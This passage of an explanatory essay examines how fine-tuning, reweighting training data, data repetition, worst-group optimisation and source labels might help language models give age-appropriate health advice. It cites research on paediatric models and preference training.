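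The measured effect of fine-tuning depends on whether the answer key is current. On older lung cancer questions from *MedGUIDE*, the best updated model's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. Only 43.8% of those questions still agreed with the current guideline, so up-to-date answers often counted as wrong. On lung cancer cases with a current key, the same model's score rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. A benchmark with only adult answers would penalise correct advice for teenagers in the same way.

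*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) describes a useful way to check whether a model still gives outdated advice. In one condition, the model gets only the clinical topic. In another, it also gets an earlier recommendation, but not the evidence that led experts to revise it. A similar test for a fine-tuned chatbot would have a 15-year-old ask the exercise question twice, once on its own and once after mentioning that she has read about a target of 150 minutes a week.

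Updates also have to work repeatedly. The lung cancer guideline goes through four to six versions a year, according to Huang and colleagues. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that many successive edits damage a model's ability to weigh outside documents, even on unedited facts. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, a Qwen2.5 model did no better than chance on a general knowledge test. These results concern direct editing, and ordinary fine-tuning may hold up better, but a chatbot that became worse at using retrieved guidelines would benefit less from one of the more promising remedies for missing guidance.

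### Models for children's health

Few studies fine-tune a model for young patients. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, a review of 40 studies, found that 30 used only existing models, six fine-tuned a model on paediatric data, and four did both.

*PediatricsGPT* (2024) presents a Chinese model trained on more than 300,000 examples, including material from paediatric textbooks and over 500 disease guidelines. On questions about children's health, the larger version scored 60.9 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers. Baichuan2-13B, from the family of models it was built on, scored 47.0. Word overlap is a poor test of advice, because "at least 150 minutes a week" and "at least 420 minutes a week" share nearly every word. The developers also found that general medical skill and paediatric expertise competed during training, so they added separate small modules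 for each.

The best evidence from real use comes from *Real-World Use and Expert-Guided Optimization* (Wei, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). They studied Xiaoyi, a Chinese health assistant whose main model was fine-tuned for paediatrics and received each child's date of birth. Caregivers of 8,266 children used it between April and December 2025. Paediatricians rated 1,000 conversations from before a set of improvements and 1,000 from after. The share they judged clinically appropriate rose from 61.4% to 87.4%, and the share of individual answers with a deficiency fell from 19.4% to 6.9%.

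Those gains came from better prompts, more reference material and tools, and rules for checking answers. Both before and after these changes, the most common deficiency was advice poorly suited to the child's age or circumstances. So paediatric fine-tuning and a known date of birth were not enough to make age-appropriate advice reliable. The study didn't test the original model, so it can't show whether fine-tuning helped. Only 7.7% of the children were aged 12 to 18, and caregivers asked the questions.

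None of these studies fills in all four cells for one piece of advice. A developer who knows which users are teenagers could fine-tune a separate copy of the model for them, much as local fine-tuning gave niche film fans their own models. That could avoid much of the risk to adults. ChatGPT's separate version for ages 13 to 17 would be an obvious place to try this. The copy would still need to distinguish 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds in questions about aspirin.

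## Does reweighting the training data change it?

A developer can reweight a model's training text instead of fine-tuning the finished model. Reweighting makes some of the text count for more than its natural share. One way is a weighted loss, which multiplies the model's error on chosen pages so that each mistake there changes the network more. Another is repeated sampling, which shows the model those pages more often.

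Suppose 1% of the text about exercise gives youth guidance and the other 99% gives adult advice. If the youth pages get a weight of 50, their share of the training signal becomes:

(50 × 1) / (50 × 1 + 99) = 50 / 149, or about 34%

Adult advice then outweighs youth guidance by only two to one. With the earlier invented constants for the knowledge-overshadowing law, the relative error rate would fall from 0.40 to 0.06. But that law applies to counts of separate statements, and a model may learn less from seeing one page 50 times than from seeing 50 different pages.

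### How quickly repetition loses value

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted a formula for how the value of text declines with repetition and found that several passes over the same data still help. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated text with fresh text and found that a token on its second pass was worth 87–102% as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

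The timing of repeats also matters. Replaying each chunk of text many times in a row raised the error on unseen text by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats across training. Changing the order of the chunks within each pass changed the error by less than 0.01. A developer who shows a page 50 times should therefore space out the repeats. A loss weight of 50 applies the whole effect at once, so it might have the same drawback as consecutive replay, but Chai and Xiong didn't test weighted losses.

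Specialist text mixed with web pages is closer to the exercise example. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, repeated text from one field up to seven times and filled the rest of a fixed training budget with web pages. Models predicted unseen medical text best after three or four passes, and mathematics after five or six. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found a higher limit, though still well short of 50. Across more than 2,000 training runs, models could usefully reuse scarce text 15–20 times, depending on the amount of that text, the model's size and the computing budget.

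Too much repetition can also waste computing power. In an experiment from *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents took up 10% of the training computation. At the most damaging number of repeats, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained without repetition using 67% of the computation. Exercise guidance for teenagers is a tiny part of any general corpus, so repeating it 50 times should do little damage. Repeating every group's guidance on every topic that many times might do more damage.

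These studies measure how well a model predicts new text, but a chatbot has to recall a particular recommendation. A model could get worse at predicting new medical text and still get better at recalling the youth target. Varied wording would probably help with both. Chai and Xiong found that just splitting repeated words into different tokens each time cut the rise in error between four and 16 passes from 0.218 to 0.054 bits per byte, but slightly worsened results when there was little repetition.

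### Why weights can stop working

Reweighting multiplies each training example's error by a weight, so it has little effect once the errors are close to zero. Large networks can often fit every example in their training set, and when they do, they don't have to lose accuracy on one group to improve it on another.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one animal by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected early predictions, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship to the share of images the networks labelled as dogs.

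Their explanation draws on earlier proofs about simple linear networks. Once such a network separates two classes, further training moves its boundary towards the position farthest from the nearest examples of both classes. That position depends on where those examples lie, not on how many copies there are or how heavily each is weighted. The effect of repeated sampling should therefore fade with training, as the effect of a weighted loss does. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a more formal account.

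A penalty on large parameter values restored some of the influence of the example weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples from one class also changed the predictions. This suggests that removing adult pages might work where giving youth pages extra weight fails, though it would also discard information that adults need.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let the training procedure choose the weights. Instead of the average error, their method minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

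objective = the largest, over all groups, of the average error within the group

One test used 4,795 photographs of birds, only 56 of which showed waterbirds on land. An ordinary network learned to rely on the background to classify the birds, much as a chatbot might treat every exercise question as if it came from an adult. Another test involved identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. The third involved judging whether one sentence contradicted another, where words like "never" are an obvious but unreliable clue.

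With standard settings, worst-group training didn't help on the hair colour test. The network had learned to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, so no group had much error left to reduce. Accuracy on new photographs from the worst group was 41.1% with both worst-group and ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large parameters stopped the network from fitting the training data so closely. With that penalty, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with worst-group training and 37.8% with ordinary training.

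The table compares the methods after the researchers tuned the penalty and stopping point for each. "Equal weighting" means drawing equally often from every group.

| Method | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | Hair colour, worst group | Sentences, average | Sentences, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal weighting | 95.1% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 81.2% | 64.8% |
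| Worst-group training | 93.5% | 91.4% | 88.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Equal weighting worked well on photographs but slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on the language task. Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of others. Worst-group training avoids this by shifting weight between groups as their errors change, but it lowered average accuracy by between one and four points.

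### Does this apply to language models?

A language model in pretraining sees most text only a few times and never predicts it perfectly, so the effect of reweighting should fade less. In some cases it can't fade at all. If web pages for both groups include the question "How much exercise do I need?" without mentioning age, no network can reliably predict which figure comes next. The best it can do is match the weighted frequencies, so giving the youth pages a weight of 50 would raise the probability of the youth figure from 1% to 34%.

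If this reweighting succeeded, a third of the adults who asked without giving their age would wrongly get the youth target. When a training page states an age, a good enough model can learn both the adult and youth targets whatever the weights are, so extra weight on the youth pages helps only while the model still makes mistakes on them. Reweighting could therefore change the answer most reliably for users who haven't given their age, and do much less for a teenager who writes "I am 15".

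Fine-tuning is closer to the experiments in which the effect of weights faded, because developers may train repeatedly on a small dataset. But the effect can fade slowly. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases using the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Such fine-tuning usually takes three or four passes, so weights could still matter in a normal run, but their effect would depend on when the developer stopped.

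### Facts that are too rare to learn

Pretraining experiments give a stronger reason to expect reweighting to work, at least for guidance a model has failed to store. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people with web text and tested whether models remembered details such as a person's birthplace. A 410-million-parameter model remembered almost none of the details when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when biographies made up 40%.

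In these experiments, more training didn't make up for a low share of biographies in the data. At a 20% share, the same model was trained on each biography about 200 times, and a smaller one about 3,000 times, yet both retained almost nothing from them.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a limit on storage. A model can hold only so much information, and training devotes that space to whatever reduces the overall error most. A rare fact helps with so few predictions that general patterns in web text take priority. The minimum frequency at which a fact becomes worth storing falls as the model grows:

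minimum frequency ∝ 1 / (model size)^1.15

The exponent comes from experiments with invented biographies. With that exponent, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. If extra weight works like extra frequency, giving a fact 50 times the weight would help as much as making the model about 30 times larger.

Reweighting could therefore have a large effect or none, depending on whether it lifts a fact over the threshold. A weight that worked for one model might do nothing for a smaller one. Youth exercise guidance is probably above the threshold for frontier models already, but guidance for a rare disease may not be.

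The researchers also found two ways to raise the frequency of each fact without giving the biographies more of the training text. One was to discard some of the biographies, so that the rest appeared more often. With real Wikipedia biographies, keeping a random half made a model learn four times as many facts. The other was to add short versions containing only a name, birth date and occupation. When these added 30% to the length of the biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts. A short entry such as "ages 5–17: average 60 minutes a day" might similarly be more useful than another copy of a long guideline.

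But the web text contained no conflicting birthplaces for the invented people. The experiments show when a model learns a rare fact, but not whether it will give that fact over a more common recommendation.

### Labelling pages by source

A developer could also keep the data weights unchanged and tell the model where each page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website before each page for the first 90% of training. They used pages without these labels for the last 10%, because a model that had only seen labelled pages did worse without labels. Their model, trained on 160 billion tokens, matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

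The labels also let users steer the model. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no label, 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. Invented addresses could work too. Averaged over ten tasks, suitable addresses raised the labelled model's score by 0.5 points and an ordinary model's by only 0.1.

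Labels in the training data, such as "for adolescents" or the name of a children's hospital, could help a model keep youth and adult guidance apart. A chatbot that knew the user was 15 could then add the matching label to the prompt. Unlike giving youth guidance extra weight, this needn't shift the advice adults get towards the youth target. But the steering tests used models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and nobody knows how well the method would work after that training.

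Training with labels may also make a model worse at answering people who say little about themselves, such as a teenager who asks a one-line question. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested models on artificial languages. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was longer.

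### Spreading what a model learns to rarer words

*Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) describes a way to improve how models learn rare words without repeating any text. Normally, training rewards a model only for predicting the correct token. This method gives part of the reward for predicting tokens with similar grammatical roles, so the model also learns about rare verbs from sentences that contain common ones.

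The researchers tested whether models could pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, such as "Grace's piano teachers are known" and "Grace's piano teachers are replied". They measured frequency bias as how much more accurate a model was when the correct sentence had the more common words than when it had the rarer ones. The ordinary model's bias was 9.8 points. When half the reward went to similar tokens, the bias was −0.2 points, and overall accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.1%. When that half was spread evenly over all tokens instead, the bias was 2.7 points.

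This is the clearest case in which changing the training signal removed a preference for what is common, but the method would work badly for advice. "60" and "150" have the same grammatical role, so the method would teach the model to treat them as more alike, when the advice depends on telling them apart. The model was also tiny, with eight layers and about 10 million tokens of training text. When the researchers gradually reduced the sharing to zero during training, the final bias was between 5.2 and 7.4 points, so later ordinary training might undo such a correction.

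### Protecting the worst-served group of raters

Developers can also reweight people's preferences. Standard preference training can favour a majority's mild preference over a minority's strong need. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of group size by training one reward model on the choices of two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, the model's accuracy on the second group fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing.

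Their remedy learns a separate reward model for each group, then trains the assistant to maximise:

the lowest average reward of any group − β × distance from the original model

The table shows how often GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |
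| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Worst-group objective | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The middle row shows roughly what perfect reweighting could achieve, so the new objective did better than balancing the groups. On two other pairs of groups, its advantage over balanced data for the second group was only two to three points, which is one or two answers on 50 test prompts. The ratings also came from GPT-4 instead of people, which probably made the groups more consistent than real ones would be.

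The method sorts raters by their choices, so it doesn't need group labels. In the experiments, it placed every simulated rater in the correct group after four rounds. But the researchers set the number of groups to two, and the method needs several choices from each rater. It would also group teenagers who liked the adult diet plan with the adults. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) starts from known groups instead. It builds the worst-group objective into direct preference optimisation by adjusting the groups' weights during training.

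Both methods protect a group's preferences, which may differ from the expert guidelines for that group. They can also produce a poor compromise. Suppose adults prefer a plain answer about aspirin, under-16s prefer one with a warning, and each group's reward is 1 for the answer it prefers and 0 for the other. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the original model, the worst-group objective would make the assistant include the warning half the time, so half the under-16s would not get it. An assistant that used the person's age could give both groups the answer they prefer.

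### Who chooses the groups?

Most of these methods require a developer to decide which groups matter and find the text or ratings that belong to them. Sagawa and colleagues could define their groups because they already knew which misleading clues the networks would use. Their method needs group labels only during training, and further tests suggested it can still work when the groups are imperfect. But with a label as broad as "adolescents", a model could do well on average and still give a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia dangerous advice about losing weight.

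Reweighting can also make the model's advice worse for people outside the chosen groups. Suppose 0.1% of the exercise text is guidance for a rare heart condition, and the developer gives the youth pages a weight of 50 but leaves the heart-condition pages at a weight of 1. The heart-condition pages' share of the training signal falls from 0.1% to 0.1 / 149, or about 0.07%. If the model was only just learning that guidance, losing a third of its share could push the guidance below the threshold.

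The experiments measured text prediction, recall of invented people, grammar, image labels and simulated preferences, but none tested advice. To find out whether reweighting helps, researchers could train copies of a model with different weights on youth guidance. They should then ask each copy for exercise advice as a teenager, as an adult, without giving an age, and as someone with a heart condition, a group whose guidance got no extra weight.
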